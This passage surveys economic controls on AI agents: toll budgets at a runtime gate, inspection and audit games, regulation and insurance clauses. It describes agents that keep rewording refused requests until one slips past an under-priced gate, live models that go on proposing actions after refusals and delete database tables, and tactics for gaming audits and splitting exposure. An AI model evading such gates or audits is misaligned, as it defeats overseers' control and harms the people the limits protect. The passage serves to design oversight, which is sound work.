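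Chen states this limit explicitly and calls the theorem a guarantee about accounting for reserves. Chen also does not claim that tolls make an agent's behaviour safer overall. An agent without a less risky way to do its task may stop working, and a charge on one step can push it towards a worse outcome elsewhere.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), a companion paper, bounds losses under a stronger assumption. Each upper estimate must cover the extra loss that the action actually causes, except with a small probability αₖ given everything that has happened so far. If these probabilities add up to at most α, the chance that any action's loss exceeds its estimate is at most α. If no loss exceeds its estimate, total extra losses stay within the total set aside, and therefore within the budget. This probabilistic ceiling on losses can require setting aside more than a ceiling on tolls. For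 the action with a 1% chance of losing £100, an allowance of αₖ = 0.25% would require setting aside the full £100, because £18.12 would fall short 1% of the time.

### When the upper estimates fail together

The budget theorem requires all the upper estimates to hold at once. If there are twenty estimates, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is only about 82%. To have 99% confidence in all twenty, an engineer could require 99.95% for each, since the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances of error.

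One way to get upper estimates is conformal prediction, which measures how far past estimates fell short and adds a margin large enough to have covered nearly all of those errors. The usual version assumes that shuffling old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. This assumption is harder to justify when the agent responds to the gate, because its response may make new cases differ from old ones.

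An agent that adapts to the gate breaks this assumption. Suppose the gate sets the toll too low for 10 of 1,000 kinds of action. An agent that chose at random would pick one of these kinds 1% of the time. An agent that varies a refused request until something passes will tend to end up with them, even if it doesn't intend to cheat, because they fit the budget. The estimates for most of the actions it takes are then wrong. Chen acknowledges that the usual method is generally invalid when an agent's choices depend on the estimates, and that versions designed for changing data are needed. The foundations paper does not prove that any of these versions withstands a determined adversary.

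### Why splitting an action does not lower the toll

An agent might also try to reduce its total charge by splitting one action into smaller ones. To prevent this, Chen charges for accumulated exposure within an accounting boundary, such as one company's refunds to one customer over a rolling period. Let E be the exposure so far and Φ(E) the total charge for that exposure, with Φ(0) = 0. The charge for an action that raises the exposure from E to E′ is Φ(E′) − Φ(E).

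If a series of actions takes the exposure from E₀ through E₁ and E₂ to E₃, the charges are

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + [Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₂)] = Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₀).

The intermediate terms cancel for any number of actions. The total depends only on where the exposure starts and ends, so splitting cannot change it.

*Insuring Every Action* includes a test with Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50) for exposures above $50 and zero below. A single $500 refund costs 675. Ten $50 coupons also cost 675, with nothing for the first and 75 for each of the other nine. Under an earlier rule that exempted any single small payment, the ten coupons cost nothing, and the gate released the full $500.

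The identity holds only if the gate attributes every action to the right boundary and updates the exposure before pricing the next action. The likely losses must also depend on the accumulated exposure and not on the order of the actions, and nobody may reset the exposure count by opening a new session or relabelling a payment. The identity does not cover an operator who spreads payments over several boundaries, so contract terms have to address that case.

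The same total toll can also lead to different outcomes. With a budget of 500, the gate would refuse the single refund but admit the first seven coupons, worth $350. Chen adds a rule that calculates the toll for a whole bundle before any part of it goes ahead, so the gate refuses all ten coupons. The rule requires the gate to detect that the coupons belong together.

### What the experiments found

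For the experiments, Chen sorted agents' actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding records and making small payments are exempt from tolls. The other four, which are changing records, destroying them, making large payments and making commitments to outside parties, incur tolls, and each has its own safe default. The agent holds no credentials and can only make proposals, much as in the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues.

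The setting closest to the refund agent is a simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios, including a routine return and a refund flagged for possible fraud. The simulator also penalizes refusing legitimate requests, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would look best. Authority here means the share of proposed actions that the gate lets through, with consequential actions weighted more heavily.

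| Control | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 0.75 | $287 |
| Toll budget of 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Toll budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Toll budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Toll budget of 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

At about three-quarters of full authority, the toll budget allowed roughly half the loss that the fixed cap did. A budget large enough to cover everything gave no protection. The first result is encouraging, but the five scenarios and their losses are invented.

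In the database setting, Chen recorded 360 sequences of proposals from three language models and replayed them under different budgets, so any difference in loss came from the gate. There was no loss with budgets up to 5,250. The mean loss was $227 at 6,250 and $947 at 6,500, where the budget could now cover deleting a table, which happened in 53% of the sequences. The upper toll for that deletion is roughly 6,400, while a wrongful deletion in a later test with live models caused a loss of $1,350. Such wide margins make the estimates safer but require a large budget.

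The other two settings replayed published records of a shopping agent and an airline agent. The budget needed to release half of the authority was 289 for customer service, 576 for shopping, 1,014 for the airline and 6,457 for the database, a 22-fold range. The 6,457 comes from the results table, but elsewhere the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested. Chen relates the order to how hard it is to undo the worst actions in each setting.

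In the live test, three models worked on two database tasks, with five runs for each combination of model, task and gate setting. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs, which was nearly automatic because the harmful actions had upper tolls far above 500. The models' reactions are more informative. After a first refusal, they made on average between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that needed a toll, depending on the model and the task, and this persistence puts the joint assumption at risk. With a budget of 6,500, two models deleted the table in every run, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

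The experiments show that the gate operates as designed, but Chen has not yet checked on fresh data whether its upper estimates cover actual losses as often as the stronger guarantee requires.

### Curves of frequency against severity

The size of the budget still has to be chosen. Other industries have faced the same choice about deaths, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means adding safety measures until the cost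 of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

A limit on one person's risk does not distinguish many small accidents from one disaster. A plant that kills one person every 10 years and a plant that kills 1,000 people every 10,000 years both cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive takes the view, in its guidance on sites with major chemical hazards (*COMAH Safety Reports*), that judgements about whether a safety measure's cost is disproportionate should reflect the possibility of large numbers of people dying at once.

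Engineers show the difference with an F–N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. The first plant has F(1) = 1/10 and F(2) = 0. The second has F(N) = 1/10,000 for every N up to 1,000. Summing F(N) over all N gives the expected deaths per year, which is 0.1 for both plants.

The same diagram can show financial losses, with pounds in place of deaths, and it can show all three kinds of ceiling. A hard cap makes the curve zero beyond the cap. A probabilistic ceiling limits the curve's height at one point, and an expected-loss ceiling limits the area under it. A regulator can also draw a line that the whole curve must stay below.

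One British criterion for major hazard sites limits accidents that harm 50 or more people to one in 5,000 years. Extending that limit to larger accidents requires choosing how steeply the permitted frequency falls as the number harmed rises. If it falls in proportion to the number harmed, accidents that harm 500 or more may happen once in 50,000 years. If it falls with the square of the number, the limit is once in 500,000 years. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a steeper decline builds in an aversion to accidents with many deaths, and regulators' criteria vary widely. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, observe that HSE clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on the tolerability of risk to groups.

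There is no agreed limit on acceptable risk from AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, and methods for judging overall risk remain underdeveloped. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, because direct estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They add that setting the acceptable level of risk in advance prevents a company from deciding, once it knows the risk, that the risk was acceptable all along. But this also gives the company an incentive to produce low risk estimates. An operator that supplied the simulator behind Chen's tolls would have the same incentive.

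### Asking the public

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these levels. Regulators have consulted the public before. HSE, for example, received more than 150 responses to a draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. AI developers have done less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what risk is acceptable.

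In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on connecting its Safeguarded AI programme to society. One aim was to find ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which are F–N curves that express how much risk people will accept. ARIA funded six teams, one of which studies how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences.

That team's work led to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to turn individual consent into collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they accept. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

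The rules can give quite different ceilings. Suppose 100 shop owners consider ten monthly limits for the refund agent, from £1,000 to £10,000 in steps of £1,000. Seventy accept all ten. The other thirty prefer lower limits and reject anything above £5,000.

| Rule | Highest limit that passes |
|---|---|
| At least half the owners accept it | £10,000 |
| Disapproval veto core | £8,000 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | £6,000 |
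| Approval-weighted veto core, then removal of clearly inferior options | £5,000 |

Under the disapproval veto core, a group that makes up 30% of the voters can block an option if every member rejects it and they all prefer the same set of other options, provided that set contains more than 70% of all the options. The thirty owners prefer nine limits to £10,000 and eight to £9,000, so they can block both. They prefer only seven to £8,000, which is exactly 70%, so they can't block it. The approval-weighted version compares the size of the group with the number of voters who accept the option, which here is 30 against 70. This lowers the threshold from 70% to about 57%, so the owners can also block £8,000 and £7,000. The last rule leaves only the limits that everyone accepts.

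Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including ratings of AI responses to ethical questions and survey answers about who should receive donated kidneys. In 50 of 319 cases on AI responses and 37 of 60 on kidneys, simple majority approval let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. The disapproval veto core sometimes let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted. The approval-weighted version made neither error in any dataset.

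All of this assumes that people report their views truthfully, and Dong and colleagues leave the incentives to future work. For choosing a single number, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends procedures based on the median. If five owners propose £2,000, £4,000, £5,000, £8,000 and £20,000, the median is £5,000. The last owner could demand £1 million without changing the median, while the average would rise from £7,800 to £203,800.

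A risk curve is harder to agree on than a single number, because it sets a limit at every level of severity. Dong and colleagues have not found a way to compute all the options that are acceptable under their veto rules when the possible options form a continuum, as risk curves do.

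## When an operator gains by keeping to the rules

Even if every shop owner accepts a limit, it protects the shops only while the operator sends refunds through the gate. The operator has reason to do that only if bypassing the gate would cost it at least the £5,000 a month it saves by doing so. That cost usually depends on how likely somebody is to discover the bypass and how much the operator would then lose.

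### The compliance condition

Let g be the operator's gain from a month's departure, p the detection probability for that month and S the sanction, which includes fines, forfeited deposits and lost business. Using the gate pays the operator 0. If the operator keeps the gain even after detection, going around the gate pays g − pS on average. Using the gate is therefore at least as good when

pS ≥ g.

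With a gain of £5,000 and a detection probability of 0.25, the sanction must reach £5,000 / 0.25 = £20,000. If the shops can also take back the £5,000, a fine of £15,000 is enough, because an operator who is caught then loses £20,000 in total.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a version of it for people who fake information on applications, such as borrowers who overstate their assets. Applicants gain nothing by faking exactly when the detection probability times the stakes is at least the "rent", which is what faking saves compared with their best honest alternative. By that definition, the refund operator's £5,000 gain depends on the cost of reviewing claims. A tool that halved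 this cost would halve the gain and reduce the required sanction to £10,000.

Their worked example also shows that deterring one kind of cheating can lead to another. An applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure at a cost of 0.3, or fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs the applicant another 2. If the lender catches 5% of all fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant fakes the asset figure. If it catches 40%, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential honestly. But if it catches 40% of asset fakes and still only 5% of income fakes, the applicant fakes the income figure. Similarly, the refund operator could keep the gate but tell its reviewers to approve everything unread. Payment records would reveal a bypass of the gate but not careless reviewing, so the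 condition has to hold separately for each way of breaking the rules, using the gain and detection probability specific to it.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the condition to India's data protection law. They assume that compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, that the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and that the loss of reputation would cost another billion. Complying is then cheaper if the chance of a sanction exceeds 100 / 3,500, or about 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. In their model, though, a company is sanctioned only if a data breach happens and the regulator then detects and punishes it. A company that doesn't comply pays nothing unless all three happen, so a 2.9% chance of a sanction is harder to reach than it looks.

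The condition assumes that a firm weighs gains and sanctions as a single decision-maker. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings may gain from departing from the rules even when doing so costs the firm more than it saves. In that case, the manager's own gain and sanction are the ones that matter. The condition also doesn't cover accidents, such as the four million faulty orders that Knight Capital sent unintentionally.

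### When the operator cannot pay

The condition depends only on the product of the detection probability p and the sanction S, so a regulator might hope to save on inspectors by raising the sanction. A £5 million sanction with a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection has the same expected cost, £5,000, as a £20,000 sanction with a 1 in 4 chance.

One objection is that inspectors make mistakes. If an operator that uses the gate still faces a chance f of a wrongful sanction, its expected payoff from complying is −fS, and the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ g. With f = 0.05, the required sanction rises from £20,000 to £25,000, and an honest operator loses an average of £1,250 a month, which might drive it out of business. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter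 penalties and more checks.

The other objection is that the operator may not have £5 million. If the shops can collect at most £12,000, any larger penalty is in effect a penalty of £12,000, and the probability of detection must rise to 5,000 / 12,000, or about 0.42.

Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed the general problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. It has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm it could never pay for, so it takes too few precautions and has less reason to insure. Suppose a £2,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a £100,000 loss from 10% to 5%. The safeguard saves £5,000 on average, so it is worth buying. But an operator with only £12,000 to lose would save just 5% of that, or £600, so it does not buy the safeguard.

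Capping the possible loss below what the operator can pay closes this gap. If the gate limits the loss to £10,000, which the operator can pay in full, the same safeguard prevents an average of £500 in harm and saves the operator the same amount. The operator still declines to spend £2,000 on the safeguard, but that is now the right decision because the expense exceeds the harm prevented. Since the operator is liable for the whole loss and can pay it, it would buy any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented.

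The period the ceiling covers also has to match the time it takes to discover a breach. The refund agent's ceiling applies to one month. If false refunds take three months to discover, the operator could owe £30,000 before anyone demands payment, and assets of £12,000 would no longer cover it.

All of this assumes that the operator uses the gate. If the operator bypasses it, the ceiling no longer applies, and the operator is judgment-proof again just when liability is most needed. One remedy is for the operator to leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if caught bypassing the gate, so that nobody has to collect the money afterwards. The deposit must be large enough for the loss that is possible without the gate. Suppose the payment account can hold up to £60,000 of the shops' money, a fraudster could take all of it once the gate is bypassed, and the operator has no other assets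 at stake.

| Deposit | Expected sanction for a month's bypass | Loss left uncovered if the account is emptied |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000, matching the ceiling | £2,500, half the gain | £50,000 |
| £20,000 | £5,000, equal to the gain | £40,000 |
| £60,000 | £15,000, three times the gain | None |

The operator can't use money held in a deposit for anything else. At a cost of capital of 8% a year, a £60,000 deposit costs the operator £400 a month. The shops could reduce that cost by having the payment provider limit the account's balance to £20,000, since a £20,000 deposit would then be enough both to deter the operator from breaking the rules and to compensate the shops if it did. An insurer could also promise the money in place of a deposit, on its own conditions.

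### Inspectors have payoffs too

So far we have treated the detection probability as given. In practice someone has to check, and checking costs money. Suppose the shops appoint an inspector who can check the payment records each month for £600 and would certainly find any bypass. Finding one is worth £6,000 to the inspector in fees and reputation, and costs the operator £20,000. In each pair of payoffs, the operator's comes first.

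| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator uses the gate** | 0, −600 | 0, 0 |
| **Operator goes around the gate** | −15,000, 5,400 | 5,000, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the inspector always checked, the operator would use the gate. Checking would then waste £600, so the inspector would stop, and the operator would bypass the gate again.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A player does this only if both of its choices have the same expected payoff, and this condition is enough to solve the game. Let x be the probability that the operator departs from the rules and y the probability that the inspector checks.

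- The inspector is indifferent when 6,000x = 600, so x = 0.1.
- The operator is indifferent when 20,000y = 5,000, so y = 0.25.

The operator departs in one month out of ten, and the inspector checks in one out of four.

If the sanction doubles to £40,000, the operator's equation becomes 40,000y = 5,000, so the inspector checks half as often, in one month out of eight. The inspector's equation does not change, so the operator still departs in one month out of ten despite the larger sanction. If the operator departed less often, checking would no longer be worthwhile, the inspector would stop, and departing would become profitable again.

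Agarwal and colleagues, whose potential violator is an AI model in training, solve a more general version in which the inspector also pays a price for each check that finds nothing wrong. The share of compliant behaviour is

(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + price of a fruitless check),

which does not contain the violator's penalty. If every fruitless check cost the refund inspector an extra £400 in complaints from the operator, compliance would fall from 90% to about 84%. Halving the cost of a check in the original game would raise it to 95%. A larger penalty can reduce violations too if the inspector gets the money. With the £20,000 going to the inspector on top of the £6,000, departures would fall to about 2%.

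Even the original 10% chance that the operator bypasses the gate is far too high for a safety case. If the operator chooses independently each month, the chance of at least one bypass in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

People do not play this game quite as the theory predicts. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker found that higher punishments made inspectors inspect less, as the theory predicts, but also reduced offending, contrary to the theory. In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who complied, in a game where theory predicted that fines would reduce violations and bonuses would increase them. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

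These results are mildly encouraging for anyone relying on fines, since people seem to respond directly to a penalty without fully working out how inspectors will react. But the participants were playing for small sums, and a company with lawyers and a compliance department may come closer to the equilibrium. It would be unwise for a safety case to depend on the operator failing to anticipate the inspectors' response.

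### Committing to an audit plan

The inspector's difficulty comes from deciding month by month whether a check is worthwhile. An inspector who commits in advance to a public plan is instead playing what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. Suppose the inspector announces a 26% chance of a check each month. Going around the gate would then cost the operator £5,200 on average and gain it £5,000, so the operator always uses the gate. The checks cost an average of £156 a month.

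A larger sanction becomes useful again when the inspector commits to a plan in advance. With a sanction of £40,000, a 13% chance of a check is enough, and the cost falls to £78. But if the plan works, the inspector never finds a violation, so an inspector paid only for catches would lose £156 a month. The shops would have to pay the inspector a fee for carrying out the plan instead.

They would also need to know that the inspector had carried it out, because once the operator complies, each check looks like a waste. A public random draw and a published record of checks would help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume commitment throughout and regard it as realistic where rules or institutions fix the checks, as with published audit criteria or compulsory exam proctoring.

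Security agencies have used such plans for years. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, list the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and credit the method with saving the American government more than $100 million. In these "security games", a defender assigns limited resources at random among many targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one target. The same method would let one inspector watch several operators. If a second operator could gain £2,000 a month from a bypass and faced the same £20,000 sanction, the inspector would need to check it with a probability of 10%. Each month the inspector could draw a number from 1 to 100, visit the first operator on 1 to 25, visit the second on 26 to 35, and visit neither otherwise.

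Kim and colleagues propose using these games to decide which human feedback to recheck before an AI model trains on it, and how to divide scarce safety reviewers between fields such as coding, where errors are common but usually do little harm, and medicine, where they are rarer but more harmful. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate, especially for rare disasters. They also assume a very well-informed attacker. They defend this assumption as cautious because outsiders can often partly learn which items are rechecked, and a plan that works when the attacker knows all of it should still work after a leak.

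In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare disclosed and secret inspection of AI operators that must remove people's data from trained models. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the operator is tempted to do it badly, and an auditor can only test statistically whether traces remain. Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor gets more compliance for the money by disclosing the intensity of inspection in advance, even though secrecy looks like an advantage. In simulations based on real data, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing method, and the operator's by up to 75%. The 2,549% figure probably reflects a small starting payoff, so it is better evidence that disclosure helps the auditor than of how much it helps.

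They also find that an auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough removal harder, so the operator does it less well, and poor removal is easier to detect. The probability of detection therefore depends on how far the operator departs from the rules as well as on how much the auditor inspects.

### How much an audit finds

A visit from an inspector doesn't guarantee detection. Darapaneni and colleagues consider a company with 20 controls, of which an auditor inspects 8 at random and has a 0.8 chance of spotting a flaw in any control inspected. The chance of finding a particular flaw is (8/20) × 0.8 = 0.32 per audit. Over three yearly audits it is

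1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.69.

They recommend improving the chance of spotting a flaw, or aiming inspections at the riskiest controls, before hiring more auditors, because automated checks are cheap. Wider inspection would detect more, although at greater cost. Inspecting all 20 controls would raise the chance that one audit detects a flaw to 0.80, while perfect inspection of 8 controls would raise it only to 0.40.

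The 0.69 figure is correct only if the auditor's misses are independent from year to year. Suppose instead that one flaw in five is of a kind the auditor's tests can never reveal, and that the tests always reveal the others. The chance per audit is still 0.32, but over three audits it is about 0.63, and it cannot exceed 0.80 however many audits there are.

When the operator gains every year from breaking a rule, the sanction needed to deter it is the same whether calculated over one year or three. If the gate is one of the 20 controls and going around it saves the operator £60,000 a year, then with one audit a year the sanction must be at least £60,000 / 0.32 = £187,500. Over three years detection is more likely, but the operator also keeps gaining until it is detected, for an expected total of about £128,500. Dividing that by the three-year probability of detection gives £187,500 again.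 More frequent audits reduce the sanction needed because they shorten the time in which gains build up. With the same audit every month, £15,625 would be enough. The three-year probability is the right one to use for a one-off gain that leaves a lasting flaw, such as the saving from never installing a control.

An auditor could also rotate through the controls so that three audits cover all 20. This would find a randomly placed flaw about 83% of the time, but the operator would know that controls already inspected would not be inspected again until the others had been.

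### False reports

Auditors often work from figures the company itself supplies. Misreporting them is a departure, and it also makes other departures harder to detect. If false logs hid half the bypasses the refund inspector would otherwise find, the detection probability would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the required sanction would double to £40,000.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that must report a safety or fairness figure again and again, as the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act require in various forms. There are twelve reporting rounds, and the auditor checks some of them against the truth. The auditor allows for chance by accepting any gap smaller than

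1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is the reported share and n the number of cases behind it. For a share near 50%, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that inflates its figure by 5 points would fail the first test and pass the second, so it can escape by reporting on fewer cases.

They test five tactics against five audit policies. A company can inflate the figure, shrink the sample, report old figures, pick the most flattering of several definitions, or report honestly only when it expects an audit. The table shows three of the tactics, each with a 5-point inflation, against an auditor who checks every third round on a published schedule.

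| Tactic | Ordinary audit | Audit with a minimum of 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inflate every report | Detected at the first audit | Detected at the first audit |
| Inflate and shrink the sample to 100 cases | Never detected | Detected at the first audit |
| Inflate only in rounds without an audit | Never detected | Never detected |

The drawback of the minimum sample is that the auditor would also flag an honest company with few cases to report. Auditing every round after a suspicious gap halved the unaudited misreporting by a company that inflated every report. It had no effect on a company that was honest whenever an audit was due, because the auditor never saw a gap.

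Keeping the dates secret stopped that last tactic. When the auditor published only the method of drawing random dates, a company had to either inflate all its reports or guess when to be honest. The auditor detected both approaches in all 30 simulated runs. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' case for disclosure, because the operator needs to know how likely an audit is. A company that also knows the dates can reduce its probability of detection to zero, and then no sanction is large enough to meet the compliance condition.

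Burnat and Davidson give the company no payoffs, so their simulation shows which tactics would work but not which ones a company would choose. They also don't estimate how common the tactics are. The five tactics are still a useful list of things for a safety case to rule out. A reviewer can ask who chose the sample and the definition of the figure, and whether the company knew when anyone would check.

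### California's penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under this approach AI companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

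The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

The fine is small relative to the developer's revenue, but whether it meets the compliance condition depends on the gain from breaking the rules. If this developer could earn an extra $20 million by concealing a bad test result and releasing a model a week earlier, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. With a detection probability of 0.25, the total sanction would have to reach $80 million.

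The other $79 million could come from several places. The attorney general might count more than one violation. Business customers might leave a supplier that had lied about safety. People harmed by the model might sue, and so might investors, over misleading statements. A court order to withdraw the model would cost a large developer far more than any fine under the act. For a company that sells mainly on trust, these losses could easily exceed $79 million, so the small fine alone does not show that lying is profitable. But nearly all of these losses depend on somebody discovering the lie, and none has a fixed size that a safety case could cite. A developer that relied on them would have to estimate them, and it would have an incentive to overestimate.

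The law therefore has to rely heavily on its verification provisions. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and it urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both changes would make violations more likely to be detected, which would raise the expected penalty from every kind of sanction.

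### Independent verification in Britain

Britain has no equivalent law. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, but it is not a regulator. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

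No rule requires a developer to accept a test, so declining one does not count as a breach under the compliance condition, and the developer's only loss is any damage to its reputation. Filling several of the other gaps the committee identified would strengthen the condition. Statutory access to models, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would make detection more likely, while liability for harm and a power to halt deployment would increase the sanction. The committee wants the government to address all ten gaps, and warns that no single approach will be enough.

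Two months earlier, in the notice *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee proposed asking the companies whether they should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing. A company that makes this decision sets its own detection probability. The committee also planned to ask what prevents competition from causing a race to the bottom in safety. Competition affects the other side of the condition, because a company gains more by skipping a test when its rivals are close.

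Verifiers will need a reason to report what they find. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in law and economics that proposed rewarding enforcers enough that they would not gain by colluding with offenders. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss firms that will manage people's data consents in India, and warn that an intermediary paid by one side of a market will serve that side unless someone enforces its duty to the other. In the refund example, if the operator were the inspector's client and reporting a bypass meant losing a £4,000 contract, catching a bypass would be worth £2,000 to the inspector instead of £6,000. Departures would then rise from one month in ten to three in ten, with the sanction and the cost of a check unchanged.

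## Insurance contracts that close the operator's ways around a limit

An insurer that covers the refund agent loses money whenever the shops make a claim, so unlike an inspector paid by the operator, it has a reason to look for bypassed gates. But insurance also weakens the operator's reason to follow the rules, because the insurer covers the losses. The £20,000 sanction just offsets the gain from a bypass. If a policy reimbursed 90% of the sanction, the operator's expected loss would fall from £5,000 a month to £500, and the bypass would be profitable.

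Liability insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. This exclusion restores the sanction, but it leaves the shops without cover in the months when nothing limits their losses. It also gives the insurer less reason to look for a bypass beforehand, because the insurer can refuse a claim if it discovers one afterwards. A surety bond handles both problems better. The guarantor pays the shops whatever the operator did, then recovers the money from the operator. Because the guarantor loses money if the operator can't repay, it has reason to check the gate and demand collateral. The operator pays a fee for the bond but doesn't have to lock up a £60,000 deposit.

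An insurer can also use its prices to deter bypasses. If it withdrew a discount of £2,000 a month for ten months after finding a bypass, the operator would lose £20,000 without anyone going to court. This deters only an operator that needs the cover, for example because the shops insist on it.

### Five ways to game the contract

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) works out which clauses an insurance contract needs to stop an operator from gaming it. The paper combines a runtime guarantee with a strategic operator more directly than any work so far. It starts from Chen's toll budget, which charges the operator for the risk of each action. Chen's two earlier papers took the operator's conduct as given, but here the operator chooses what to deploy and what to report, and wants the most business value for the least cost. Chen lists five ways the operator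 could game the contract.

| What the operator does | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|
| Splits a large action into small ones within one account | The charge depends only on the account's total exposure |
| Chooses the safe default after seeing the toll | The contract fixes every safe default in advance |
| Spreads actions over several accounts, sessions or related companies | The insurer charges for the combined exposure of everything under common control |
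| Runs a model whose requests often fail before the gate can price them | A human handles each failure, and the operator pays a fee |
| Declares a reliable model and runs a riskier one | Each declared model has its own terms, and a detected mismatch brings a penalty |

The clauses on splitting within an account and on safe defaults were already part of Chen's original design. The other three are new.

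### Spreading exposure over several accounts

Suppose the toll for an account equals the square of its exposure, so that large concentrations cost disproportionately more. Ten units of exposure in one account cost 10² = 100. Splitting them equally between two accounts reduces the total to 5² + 5² = 50, and splitting them equally among ten reduces it to 10. The refund operator could lower its toll this way by setting up a second company or restarting the agent in a new session.

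The remedy is to add up the exposure first and apply the toll to the total. The operator then owes 100 however it divides the ten units. In Chen's example, a firm has $1,000 of refunds to pay, and each account exempts the first $100. Splitting the refunds evenly across ten accounts would incur no toll, but a 50% toll on the combined total comes to $500. Under a more cautious version of the clause, the operator pays the toll on the total or the sum of the separate tolls, whichever is larger, in case the insurer has set the schedule for the total too low.

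Chen's proof is short because it assumes that the insurer can observe which accounts are under common control, and that the operator can't keep actions out of the total by relabelling them, using proxy agents or trading through related parties. Insurers have contract terms for this, such as related-party rules and audit rights, but an operator can defeat them by hiding a company behind a nominee. Hiding half of the ten units would save the operator 50. If the insurer found the hidden company one time in five, the sanction would have to be at least 250 to deter the operator. The theorem doesn't include a detection probability, so a safety case would need separate evidence of how likely detection is.

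The theorem also concerns what the operator owes, and the operator may be unable to pay it. To stop the payments themselves, the gate would have to check a running total for all the accounts before each action.

### Requests that fail before the gate can price them

An agent acts by sending the gate a structured request, such as the name of a tool and an amount. If the request is malformed, the gate has no identifiable action to price. A contract might treat this as harmless and charge no toll, since nothing happened. Chen shows that this can reward an operator for running a model that doesn't work properly.

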